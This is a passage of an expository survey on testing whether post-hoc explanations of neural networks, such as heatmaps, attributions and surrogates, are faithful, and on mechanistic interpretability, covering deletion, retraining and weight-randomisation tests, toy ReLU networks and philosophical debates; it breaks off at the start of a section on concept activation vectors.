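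A high score shows that the ranking predicts how the model responds to this kind of deletion. But an image with a grey hole is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the picture is strange, regardless of what the hole covers. Lyu and colleagues point out that the problem is worse for text, because removing a word may leave a sentence ungrammatical or meaningless. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) fill the hole with a blurred copy of the image so that the result is closer to a real photograph. The outline of a hole can also reveal the shape of the object removed, so Dembinsky and colleagues cover objects in training images with a circle instead of cutting along their outlines.

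Interactions between features cause a different difficulty, because which method does better in a deletion test can depend on how many features the tester removes. Suppose the lender's score is 1 if at least one guarantor signs, plus 0.1 if the applicant has a steady job. Both guarantors have signed and the applicant has a steady job, so the score is 1.1. Occlusion gives each signature 0 and the job 0.1, while the Shapley values are 1/2 for each signature and 0.1 for the job. Deleting features in the order that occlusion suggests gives scores of 1, 1 and 0, while the Shapley order gives 1.1, 0.1 and 0. The test favors the order that lowers the score more, so occlusion does better after one deletion and worse after two.

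Lyu and colleagues regard this as the most basic weakness of such tests, because the tester implicitly treats one explanation method, the one based on removal, as the standard for judging the others. One common deletion score is equivalent to occlusion when there is a limit on the number of features removed. One can also search directly for the words with the best deletion score, without using an explanation method.

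### Retraining after removal

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain") that avoids unfamiliar inputs. The tester computes attributions for all the images, removes the highest-ranked pixels from both the training and the test data, and trains a new network on what remains, so the test images have the same kind of gaps as the training images. The more accuracy the new network loses compared with the original, the better the explanation method scores.

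Lyu and colleagues report that image classifiers kept decent accuracy in experiments that removed 90% of the input features. This suggests that much of the drop in accuracy in an ordinary deletion test can come from the altered images being unfamiliar to the model, rather than from the loss of important pixels.

A large loss of accuracy after retraining shows that the deleted pixels contained information that a new network could not find elsewhere in the image. This result depends on the data as much as on the model. In the earlier example, the model reads only income. If every high earner in the data owns a home and the tester removes income and retrains, the new model learns to read home ownership and is as accurate as before. An explanation that correctly credits income alone therefore gets the worst possible score. Lyu and colleagues object more generally that the retrained network is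 no longer the one that needed explaining. In this test too, the shape of the deleted region can leak the label, for example if the method always removes a dog-shaped region from pictures of dogs.

### Agreement with a surrogate

Some explanations, such as LIME's weighted sum or a short decision tree fitted to a network's outputs, can make predictions of their own. An explanation that can stand in for the model in this way is called a surrogate. The obvious test of its faithfulness is to run it and the model on new inputs and count how often they agree. Lyu and colleagues recommend this test, among others, and consider it most rigorous when the prediction follows directly from the explanation.

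How faithful a surrogate appears depends on how its agreement with the model is measured. For the lender who needs one signature, LIME's equal-weight fit is off by 1/4 for every combination and accounts for two-thirds of the variance in the output. But if any value above 0.5 counts as an approval, the fit predicts all four decisions correctly, as does LIME's fit for the lender who needs both signatures. A surrogate can therefore predict every decision even though a reader can't predict either lender's decisions from its heatmap, because the heatmap leaves out the intercept.

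High agreement between a surrogate's predictions and the model's doesn't show that they use the same features, which was the problem with ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. The agreement is also established only for inputs like those tested. A surrogate fitted to ordinary applicants may fail for unusual ones, who are often the people who want an explanation.

Some explanations, such as written reasons, can't make predictions themselves, so researchers test them with a simulator, which is a person or a second model that sees the input and the explanation and guesses the first model's output. The usual score is how much the explanation improves the guesses. An explanation can raise this score by giving away the answer, and one that just states the answer makes the simulator right every time. Less obviously, if a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and its explanations contain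 the word "not" whenever it answers "contradiction", the simulator needs only to look for "not". Researchers have tried to correct for this, for instance by showing explanations to the simulator during its training but not during the test. When the simulator is a person, a wrong guess may mean that the explanation was unfaithful or only that it was hard to understand.

### Randomising the weights

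The best-known test of heatmaps involves damaging the model instead of the input. A network's weights contain what it has learned, so a heatmap that stays the same when random numbers replace the weights cannot show what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into an experiment:

1. Compute a heatmap for the trained network.
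2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers, and compute the heatmap again.
3. Do the same for the next layer down, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Compare each new heatmap with the original.

They randomised their main model, Inception v3, in 17 stages. It is an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They also used two smaller kinds of network, trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. The methods included the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at each layer on the way back to the pixels, which produces crisp, attractive pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Guided Backpropagation result by the Grad-CAM result.

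The gradient and Grad-CAM passed the test because their heatmaps changed as the network lost its trained weights. The heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed for any network or dataset, even when no trained weights remained.

The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on whether the signs of the attributions were kept. In heatmaps of absolute values, which show how strongly each pixel counts but not in which direction, the outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomisation. With signs, the rank correlation between the old and new heatmaps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input. An image of a handwritten digit on a black background has zeros everywhere except in the digit, so the product shows the digit even if the gradient is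 pure noise.

In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images. Their network memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, although the network had learned nothing general about digits. Heatmaps from Integrated Gradients changed, mainly in sign, but an analyst could still have mistaken them for legitimate ones.

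Adebayo and colleagues compared the failed methods' heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using any model, and found them strikingly similar. They traced part of the similarity to the design of image networks. A layer applies the same small filter everywhere, so it responds differently at an edge than in a uniform area, whatever its weights are. Such heatmaps may therefore contain some information about the architecture, but they cannot help find a fault in what the model has learned. The experiments were also strong evidence against choosing a method by how its heatmaps look, since the sharpest ones depended least on the model.

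### What the randomisation test can miss

Later researchers objected more to how the test measured the principle than to the principle itself. Binder and colleagues recount the criticism that Integrated Gradients failed because the test took absolute values, since it passes when the signs are kept. Adebayo and colleagues' own signed comparison is consistent with this.

Another objection is that in an ordinary photograph, the object that determines the label is also the most conspicuous thing in the picture, so a good heatmap and an edge detector will mark much the same pixels. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on images with several objects, such as a shape and a digit. One network learned to name the shape and another the digit, so a faithful heatmap should mark different objects for the two. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both passed, since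 their heatmaps marked the right object and differed from those of a random network. On this evidence, part of the failure in 2018 came from the choice of pictures.

Binder and colleagues' own objections are more mathematical. Researchers often compare heatmaps with the structural similarity index, SSIM, which is 1 for identical images. For patches A and B at the same place in two heatmaps, one factor of the index is

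(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a small constant. If both heatmaps are independent random noise, the covariance is zero and the whole factor is close to zero. In this test a low similarity is a good result, so a program that ignored the network and drew random dots would get a nearly perfect score. The plain gradient is a noisy method, which may be one reason why it did well. A pass therefore shows that the heatmap changed, but not that it was informative in the first place.

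The test also starts by randomising only the top layers, so the lower layers still pick out the same patterns in the image and ignore the same smooth areas. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot either, and a faithful heatmap must leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues observed this in VGG-16, another image classifier. In ResNet-34, where connections carry information past some layers unchanged, the class scores stayed correlated with the original scores after they randomised a single layer, so a heatmap that changed completely would have been wrong.

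They also found that the tests can give opposite rankings. Guided Backpropagation does badly under randomisation, but in an occlusion test it and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output score among the units of each layer in turn, back to the pixels.

These results are compatible because the two tests measure different things. Covering the edges of the main object lowers the score for most labels a network might give, so a method that marks edges can do well under occlusion. But if its heatmap barely depends on the upper layers, it can't explain why the network chose "husky" over "flute". Binder and colleagues accept that a good method should be sensitive to the weights, but conclude that the randomisation test should not be used alone to rank methods,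 which seems right. The objections about partly intact layers don't apply to a heatmap that stays the same after every weight has been randomised.

Researchers now also use random networks for statistical tests. The random networks serve as null models, which are networks known to lack the mechanism sought. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain scan that seemed to find activity in a dead fish, describes a test that uses many null models. The researcher chooses a number T that measures how well an explanation fits its network. For attribution, T could be the correlation between the scores and the effects of changing the features. The researcher computes T for the trained network and for, say, 99 random ones with the same architecture. If training made no difference, the trained network would have a 1 in 100 chance of having the highest T. Random dots fail this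 test because they don't correlate with the effects of changing the features.

An accurate attribution method can still fail this comparison, though. A random network also computes some function, so a method that measured those effects perfectly would get a correlation of 1 for every random network as well as for the trained one, and would not beat the null models. The comparison is more useful when success on a random network would be suspicious, as when a researcher claims to have found a learned mechanism.

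### When methods disagree

If two methods give different heatmaps for the same output, the user has to decide which to believe. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in 2022. How large the disagreement is depends on how one counts it. Suppose two methods explain a loan score as follows:

| Feature | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +5 | +3 |
| Savings | +3 | +4 |
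| Debt | −2 | −1 |
| Age | +1 | −2 |

The two methods choose the same top two features, so they agree completely by that measure. They rank those two in opposite order, so their agreement on rank within the top two is zero. They agree on the sign of three of the four features. The rank correlation, which compares the whole order by size and is 1 for identical orders, is 0.6. An applicant who wants to know whether her age counted against her would care only about the sign in the last row, where the methods disagree.

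Two methods may disagree because they answer different questions, so disagreement does not prove that either is wrong. It is a fault only between methods meant to measure the same thing, and many users do not know precisely what their method measures. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 23.5% of the 34 researchers and practitioners said that they hadn't known which method to choose, and 26.5% had been unsure how to set its parameters. Asked why they had picked their method, 52.9% named ease of use or good documentation, 47.1% named popularity, and only 29.4% mentioned rigorous research. When methods conflict, users may therefore often choose between them based on convenience.

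Testing for faithfulness would be a better way to decide, but the tests also conflict, as they do for Guided Backpropagation. Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that no single test covers every aspect of faithfulness. Users therefore have to choose a test based on the decision that depends on the explanation. Someone who wants to know which pixels to cover to change the label should rely on a deletion test, while someone looking for errors in what the network learned should first check that the heatmap depends on the weights.

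### What researchers do in practice

Of the 617 papers in Moshkovitz and colleagues' literature survey, 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 11% included a user study. The main contribution of 77% was a new method, but only 11% formally defined explainability or interpretability. User studies were more common in smaller samples from two 2025 conferences, appearing in about 19% of papers from a computer-vision conference and about 20% from a language-processing conference.

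The 56% figure needs some caution. It comes from the language model that sorted the papers by topic. That model agreed with the researchers on 88% of only 25 answers, so its true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. It recorded what the papers claimed without checking whether their tests were sound. Only about a quarter of the papers were mainly about post-hoc explanation, so the share for post-hoc methods alone may differ.

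The survey of people suggests that testing is often informal. Five of the 34 respondents had not evaluated whether their explanations were correct, but assumed they were because they matched their expectations. Three more had not evaluated them and weren't sure, bringing the total to eight (23.5%). A random sample of this size would only narrow the true share to between about 12% and 40%, and this sample was not random. Most of the respondents work in universities.

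The most common check was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge, which 44.1% of respondents had done. This measures plausibility, so when an expert objects to a heatmap, the comparison cannot show whether the heatmap or the model is wrong. Only 35.3% had used a quantitative measure, and 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Yet 76.5% said explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that earlier research found that some practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

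They argue that the field has worked in the wrong order, developing methods before settling what the methods were for. They want every paper to define what it explains and for whom, make claims that an experiment could refute, and choose a test of faithfulness that fits its stated aim. They also propose that researchers treat properties such as stability or sparsity as hypotheses, and use one as a measure of quality only after showing that it predicts how well people do on a particular task. They don't ask anyone to stop developing methods.

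Moshkovitz and colleagues answer three opposing views, including the view that the field is too young for foundations and should discard broken methods and try new ones rather than build theories around them. They reply that foundations can be clear goals for future methods to meet and need not be theorems about existing ones. They grant a second objection, that quick, informal work gives practitioners something useful now, but predict that shared principles will save more effort in the long run. Their surveys could not establish this prediction.

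The most interesting objection is that deep learning itself succeeded through trial and error, well ahead of its theory. One reply is that deep learning had a clear signal of progress, because anyone could see whether a new network made fewer errors, while explanation research has no such signal. The conflicting results of the deletion and randomisation tests support this reply. Trial and error may still be useful for a narrower purpose where success is easy to measure, such as finding the smallest change that reverses a decision.

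### Training a model to give better-looking explanations

If a heatmap shows that a model relies on the wrong pixels, a developer might try to train the model until the heatmap looks right. This is the idea of explanation-guided learning. In its classical form, the developer marks the relevant part of each training image and adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error + λ · mismatch between heatmap and marked region

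λ sets how much weight training gives the heatmap. Dembinsky and colleagues tested whether such training changes what the model relies on, or only the heatmap. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained networks to name the item. They also added a shortcut: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the correct label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. In one test set the shortcut was random, so a network that relied on it would do badly.

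Two of the training objectives acted on the heatmap. One penalised any attribution outside the item, and the other rewarded similarity between the heatmap and the item's outline. They raised the share of the attribution that fell on the item by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy on the images with random shortcuts rose by at most 1.6 points on average. Gradient-based heatmaps, which the training had targeted, improved most. Heatmaps from occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which depend on how the model responds to altered images, showed smaller and less consistent improvements. This suggests that the training changed the explanations more than the model's behaviour. Other research has shown that people can manipulate explanations without changing a model's predictions.

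Dembinsky and colleagues got better results when they used the marked regions to make copies of the images that showed only the item against a plain background, and trained the networks on these copies as well. Average accuracy rose by up to 4.8 points. To see what the networks relied on, the researchers showed them images with only the item or only the shortcut. The shift towards relying on the item was clearest when the shortcut was a square or a strongly matched background, both of which the plain background removes. It was weaker for the tint, which also colours the item. The gains may somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers chose λ by accuracy on the images with random shortcuts, and because real images rarely separate the relevant from the irrelevant so neatly.

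Improving a network's behaviour did not make its heatmaps more faithful either. With a background that matched the label 95% of the time, training on the item alone improved accuracy and made the network rely more on the item, but the deletion score fell for all six explanation methods. In another case, a network trained with all the objectives at once learned to rely less on the coloured square, and its heatmaps moved to the clothing, but their deletion scores also fell. Dembinsky and colleagues think that the heatmaps had changed more than the network had, so they no longer showed how much it still depended on other things. Before this training, the heatmaps had scored well despite looking wrong, because they marked the square and the network was using it.

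## Knowing what a network computes and knowing how it computes it

An explanation can be perfectly faithful to a network's outputs without showing how the network produces them. For example, two tiny networks can both return the larger of two numbers but compute it differently. Each has one hidden unit, which sits between the input and the output and applies ReLU, a very common operation that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

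A(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

B(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Network A starts with the first number, x₁, and adds the amount by which the second, x₂, exceeds it, if any. Network B starts with x₂ and adds the amount by which x₁ exceeds it, if any. For the input (2, 1), A computes 2 + 0 and B computes 1 + 1, so both output 2. A slight increase in x₁ raises both outputs by the same amount as the increase, and a slight change in x₂ affects neither, so both networks have the gradient (1, 0). With a baseline of (0, 0), occlusion gives 1 and 0, the Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5, and Integrated Gradients gives 2 and 0 for both networks.

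Ablation distinguishes the two networks. If an experimenter sets the hidden unit's activation to 0, A still outputs 2, but B's output drops to 1. For the input (1, 2), A's output drops to 1 and B's stays at 2.

A and B compute the same function, so any explanation that depends only on the function must be the same for both. A reader can't use such explanations to tell which network produced an output, however many they collect. This is harmless as long as nobody alters the networks, since they behave identically on every input, but it matters once someone changes them. Suppose an engineer wants a smaller network and deletes every unit that stays inactive during tests. If x₁ is larger in all the tests, the engineer deletes the unit in A but keeps the one in B. The smaller version of A then returns x₁ even when x₂ is larger.

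Larger networks can differ in the same way. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that take the coordinates of a point and return its colour. Running such a network on every point produces an image that shows the whole function. One network came from Picbreeder, an experiment in open-ended evolutionary search, and produced an image of a skull. The researchers trained another to produce the same image by gradient descent, the standard way of training a network. They drew each hidden neuron's activations as an image and found that the two networks produced the skull in very different ways. The evolved network mostly represented each regularity once and kept independent ones apart, while the trained network split regularities into pieces and mixed them with unrelated ones. Changing individual weights varied the picture's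 underlying concepts much better in the evolved network.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same internal disorder and that it makes them worse at generalising and learning new things. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) links tidier internal organisation to whether a network keeps old skills when it learns new ones. The skull networks can't establish what happens in large models, because each produces only one image, but they show that two trained systems can compute the same function while having little else in common.

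### Implementation invariance

Integrated Gradients was designed to give A and B the same attributions, because their outputs are always equal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) call this axiom implementation invariance in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, and *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) had already stated it. The argument is that an attribution divides the credit for an output among the inputs, a task that does not refer to anything inside the network. Also, whether training ends with A or B might depend on the random starting weights, and it would be odd if a loan applicant's explanation depended on them too.

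Integrated Gradients has the property because it uses only gradients, and the chain rule adds up an input's effects along every route to the output, so the total doesn't depend on how those effects are divided among the routes. At (2, 1) in B, for example, x₂ affects the output directly at a rate of +1 and through the hidden unit at a rate of −1. These add up to 0, the same rate as in A, where x₂ has no effect by any route.

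Whether this is an advantage depends on what the explanation is for. A regulator who wants to know which inputs a lender's decisions depend on should get the same answer for A and B, since no applicant could notice a difference. But an engineer who wants to repair or shrink the network needs the information that implementation invariance removes. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not addressed "the logic employed by the network".

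They also report a case in which attributions helped them learn about a network's internals. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein, several atoms got identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. This was suspicious because an atom's neighbours should matter. The attributions gave the researchers a reason to look, but they had to inspect the architecture to find the cause, which was that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

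### Methods that do use the internals

Not all attribution methods are implementation invariant. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP among the methods that are, and layer-wise relevance propagation and the related method DeepLIFT among those that are not. These last two methods pass the output score back through the layers using differences between the input and a baseline instead of gradients, and the chain rule does not generally hold for such differences.

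Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with another pair of equivalent networks:

F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU( ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂) )

G(x₁, x₂) = ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) )

The only difference between the networks is that F subtracts 1 after the first ReLU and G subtracts it before. For the input (3, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), both outputs rise from 0 to 1, and Integrated Gradients gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. DeepLIFT gives the same attributions for F. The sum that enters F's last unit rises by 2, from −1 to 1, but the unit's output rises by only 1, so the method halves the contributions of 3 and −1. In G, the unit that receives x₁ rises from 0 to 2 because 1 is subtracted before its ReLU. DeepLIFT then has no contributions to halve, so its attributions are 2 and −1.

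A method's scores for the inputs can depend on a network's mechanism without describing it. In its basic version, layer-wise relevance propagation passes each unit's score back to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, whether positive or negative. For the input (2, 1), this gives 2 and 0 for both A and B, so it doesn't distinguish them. Another version, which ignores negative contributions, does distinguish them, giving 2 and 0 for A but 1 and 1 for B. Yet it would also give 1 and 1 for a network that computes x₁/2 + x₂ and has no hidden unit. Someone who sees only the two scores therefore can't infer that B subtracts one number from the other, or that its output would drop to 1 without the hidden unit.

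Such methods can still be useful, and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did well in the occlusion test by Binder and colleagues. But a method's access to the network's internals is not evidence that its heatmap shows how the network works.

### Does safety require knowledge of the mechanism?

In philosophy, the most developed case for studying mechanisms comes from Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*. They argue that a society that wants safe AI systems needs to know their functional organisation, by which they mean the components that matter for a system's behaviour and the way these work together. One can lay out their argument in four premises:

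1. To use a system safely where errors are costly, people must be able to anticipate its behaviour on new inputs and to intervene in it.
2. Testing alone does not make this possible, because there are too many possible inputs.
3. Post-hoc explanations don't make it possible either, because each answers a narrow question in a particular context, and the answers do not add up to an account of the whole system.
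4. Knowledge of the functional organisation does make it possible.

They conclude that research on mechanisms is a necessary complement to testing. They want to keep post-hoc methods, which they think need fewer resources and are often sufficient, and they expect the two kinds of research to support each other.

The demand that people anticipate a system's behaviour does not by itself require them to know its mechanism. Kästner and Crook cite the European Union's AI Act, under which the human overseer of a high-risk system must understand its "relevant capacities and limitations" and be able to intervene. A person can know a limitation without knowing its cause. For example, doctors often know that a drug is dangerous for some patients before anyone knows why. An overseer can also intervene by rejecting an output or switching the system off. Only more precise interventions, such as removing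 one harmful behaviour and leaving the rest intact, require knowledge of the components.

They are right that testing has limits, since a random sample may miss a rare failure or one that occurs only with a new kind of input. This gap is more serious when a single failure would do more harm.

The claim about post-hoc explanations is true about mechanisms but needs more support about predicting behaviour. Networks A and B prove that no collection of implementation-invariant explanations can reveal a mechanism. But the two networks are also equally safe as long as nobody changes them, because they return the same output for every input. To anticipate behaviour, people need to know what a network computes on inputs that nobody has tried. Post-hoc explanations mostly don't provide this knowledge either, unless they come with a guarantee. For example, the stable region on an explanation card supports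 predictions about nearby inputs, although it doesn't identify any of the network's components.

Kästner and Crook's main example is CLIP, a model trained to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet. CLIP classifies an apple as a phone if someone sticks a paper label with the word "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests had not led anyone to expect this, and a heatmap that marks the label does not explain why CLIP relies on it. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to text about it, which made the error easy to understand and predict. This is good evidence that knowledge of components can help, but weaker evidence that people need it, because a tester who saw a heatmap mark the label on one apple would have tried other labels on other objects. However, the tester would first need a photograph of a labelled apple, while a researcher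 who knows about the neurons can think of the experiment without one.

Network A shows in miniature how a mechanism supports predictions about untested inputs. ReLU never returns a negative number, so A's formula shows at a glance that the output is never smaller than x₁, whatever the inputs are. No finite number of tests could prove that. The difficulty is to find such a formula in a trained network, and for this Kästner and Crook turn to the work of Chris Olah and his colleagues, published in the online journal *Distill*, on the image classifier InceptionV1. The investigation ran roughly as follows:

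1. The team synthesised, for each neuron in the first five convolutional layers, an image that strongly activated it, and sorted the neurons into families, such as detectors of lines or curves.
2. They traced the connections of the curve detectors back to the input and found that early neurons detect simple edges, which later neurons combine into lines and then curves.
3. They showed the curve detectors natural photographs, and then artificial curves with different colours and fills, to rule out that the neurons responded only to particular curved objects.
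4. They set the weights of a new network by hand according to their account and found that its responses closely resembled those of the original.

The last step is an unusually hard test, because a network built from a seriously mistaken account would probably have behaved differently. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, and the team could describe its algorithm in a few sentences. But curve detection is an early step in recognising an image, and the description does not predict which photographs InceptionV1 will get wrong. Kästner and Crook call the case a proof of principle. It shows that researchers can understand part of a network in detail, but does not show that they can explain a whole network well enough to judge its safety.

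Other research complicates the link between knowing a model's mechanism and predicting its behaviour. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), fully understanding a model may make it possible to predict its behaviour on unfamiliar data, but failures to generalise are still hard to detect with current methods. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) tested prediction on a task with brackets and another in which models form English questions. Across many trained models, certain attention patterns predicted whether a model would generalise by hierarchical structure, such as the nesting of brackets, but causal tests suggested that the same patterns suppressed this behaviour. A pattern can therefore reliably indicate how a model will generalise without helping to cause it. These predictions still required access to the models' internals, so they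 support the study of components even though they weaken the claim that prediction requires knowing the mechanism.

Kästner and Crook also respond to the objection that models with billions of parameters are too complex. They reply that many components repeat the same patterns, that researchers can automate part of the work, and that an abstract description may be enough for some purposes. Another objection is that developers will build new models faster than anyone can study them. Kästner and Crook say that findings may carry over between similar models, and that a requirement that takes time to meet could helpfully give policymakers time to react. They concede that no account of a mechanism will predict all of a model's effects on society.

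They distinguish a "holistic" explanation, which captures a system's entire functional structure, from a "global" one, such as a plot of how a feature affects the outputs on average, and they say that safety calls for the holistic kind. Their reply about complexity weakens this position. If an abstract and partial account can be enough, the explanation they want differs from post-hoc explanation only in degree, and one has to ask for each use which partial knowledge reduces the risk most. The argument then supports research on mechanisms wherever failures are rare, serious and hard to find by testing, but it does not show that a system is unsafe to use until someone has explained its organisation.

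### When the implementation doesn't matter

Scientists often use a model to understand something else, and its internals may then matter less. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Sullivan argues that not knowing how a model is implemented does not by itself prevent people from using it to understand a phenomenon. Her simplest example is a program that computes factorials, such as 7! = 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. A recursive program first writes out all the pending multiplications and then carries them out, while an iterative one keeps a running product. If a climate model needs factorials, a scientist can use it to explain a weather pattern without knowing which program it contains.

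She makes the same point about a famous model of segregation by the economist Thomas Schelling. Two kinds of coins lie on a board, and a coin moves to the nearest free space if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After several rounds, the board is segregated. We learn the same thing about segregation whether we run the model on a computer or by hand on a checkerboard. The model shows how segregation could arise from individual preferences alone. We need evidence that such preferences drive people's moves to conclude that real cities became segregated in this way, and researchers collected some only many years later.

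Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty" because it concerns the link between the model and its target. She considers this, not the network's opacity, the main obstacle to understanding a phenomenon with a neural network. In a later paper, she adds that what matters is which higher-level features the model relies on and how well outside evidence supports their connection with the target. Post-hoc explanations can help identify those features.

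Sullivan's position is compatible with most of what Kästner and Crook say, because they ask about the safety of a system and she asks about knowledge of the world. She also accepts that the implementation matters when the question is about the implementation, or when its details change the result. The factorial example works because everyone knows what the program is supposed to compute and can be confident that it does so for every number. Even so, a recursive program may run out of memory for a very large number before an iterative one does. Nobody has a comparable specification for a trained network. People know its outputs on the inputs they have tried, and its internals are one of the few sources of evidence about how it will behave on others. The comparison with factorials therefore can't justify ignoring a network's mechanism when its behaviour on new inputs is in doubt.

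Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, builds on her view to defend post-hoc methods in science with two ideas. The first, "mediated understanding", is that scientists gain knowledge by going back and forth between the model's behaviour, the explanation method, existing knowledge in their field, and new measurements, rather than by reading it off an explanation. The second, "bounded factivity", is that an explanation may simplify as long as its users state the limits within which it is true.

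Oh's case study is Klein and colleagues' research on pancreatic tissue from people with and without type 2 diabetes. They trained networks on images with six stains and used heatmaps and attention to see what the networks relied on. The best model relied more on nerve structures and two other cell types than on beta cells, which produce insulin and dominate the usual account of the disease. The explanations also highlighted fat cells. The researchers then measured how close fat cells were to the islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells. They were significantly closer in people with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index. The researchers proposed that the fat cells might affect the islets through chemical signals.

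The example supports Oh's claim that a fallible explanation can lead to knowledge. The researchers used the heatmaps to decide what to measure, but their justification for believing the distance is shorter comes from the measurement, which would be valid even if the heatmaps had been unfaithful. The measurement shows an association, so the idea that fat cells impair the islets is still a hypothesis.

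Oh answers Rudin's objection that post-hoc explanations are only approximate by pointing out that all scientific models simplify, including the interpretable ones Rudin recommends. This is correct, but a physicist who ignores air resistance knows what the calculation omits and can estimate the error. The user of a heatmap often doesn't know where it departs from the model, which was Rudin's complaint. Oh does require users to be aware of such departures, but concedes that the framework does not yet provide a way to measure them or specify what bounds are sufficient, and that it rests on a single case study.

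Ghassemi and colleagues also object that people see in an explanation what they expected to see. Oh replies that human experts have the same bias when they explain their own judgements, and nobody concludes that they should stop giving reasons. But that is no reason to trust either kind of explanation. The better part of the answer is the demand for independent tests, which can correct a biased reading whatever its source.

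### From a faithful explanation to a claim about the world

In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that even a completely faithful explanation of a model with excellent predictions does not establish how the phenomenon itself works. Reliability compares the model's predictions with outcomes in the world, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Neither comparison covers how the phenomenon produces its outcomes, so the two together cannot show that the model produces them in the same way.

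They support this with three cases. In one, from DeGrave and colleagues, networks trained to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays had learned differences between the sources of the images, and they lost about half their performance at new hospitals. Heatmaps correctly showed that the networks relied on regions that included the letters labelling the left or right side of the body, but it took knowledge of radiology and of the data to recognise the letters as irrelevant.

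Testing a network at new hospitals does not always expose such an error. If technicians everywhere position sick patients differently from healthy ones, a network that detects position and one that detects disease will make the same predictions for all available patients. Their predictions would differ for a sick patient positioned like a healthy one, but someone who already suspects that position is the problem has to create that case, for instance by imaging everyone in the same position.

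In the remaining case, the model agrees with the phenomenon on every possible input and relies on nothing spurious. Suppose, for example, that a natural process returns the larger of two quantities by the steps of network A, and a scientist has trained network B. Her predictions are perfect, even when she sets the two quantities herself, and an exact account of B's hidden unit is perfectly faithful to B. If she concludes that nature starts with x₂ and adds any amount by which x₁ exceeds it, she is wrong. Oh and Jin stress that this applies to a detailed analysis of circuits as much as to a heatmap, since both describe the network. The mechanistic research that Kästner and Crook recommend may help engineers control a model, but it does not show scientists whether nature works the same way.

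The scientist could try to avoid the problem by building known causal structure into the model. Oh and Jin accept that this can work, but point out that the structure then comes from what she already knew, not from the explanation. A constraint also determines how the model works only at the level of detail it specifies. If she requires one part to compare the two quantities, the model can still make the comparison by steps that don't occur in nature.

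Oh and Jin go too far when they write that credentials which would be equally good if a belief were false cannot justify the belief when it is true. Much ordinary evidence is like this to some degree. A healthy person can test positive for a disease, but the result still counts as evidence if positive results are more common among the sick. Similarly, if networks that predict a phenomenon perfectly usually share its structure, a perfect model would give some support to a claim about that structure. But nobody can find out how often they do from one model and its explanation. Finding out would take many cases in which scientists already know the structure, so Oh and Jin are still right that the justification needs outside knowledge.

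Explanations still have a weaker use. A faithful account of a reliable model can suggest how a phenomenon might work, provided that prior theory, evidence from better-known systems or a possible experiment gives scientists a reason to take the suggestion seriously. The diabetes research is an example. The tissue measurements support the claim that fat cells lie closer to the islets of people with the disease. The networks' reliance on nerve structures is a reason to study those nerves, but not yet a reason to believe that they contribute to diabetes.

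## Attribution applied to a network's internal components

Researchers can use attribution to score a network's thousands of internal components by how much they matter, much as a heatmap program scores the thousands of pixels in an image. The mathematics is almost the same, with a component's activation in place of an input feature, and several of the same errors occur. But a component's score is easy to check, at least one component at a time, because researchers can change the component's activation and rerun the rest of the network.

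### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method called TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". It measures how a class score responds to a concept that the user chooses, such as "striped":

1. The user collects pictures that show the concept and a set of random pictures.
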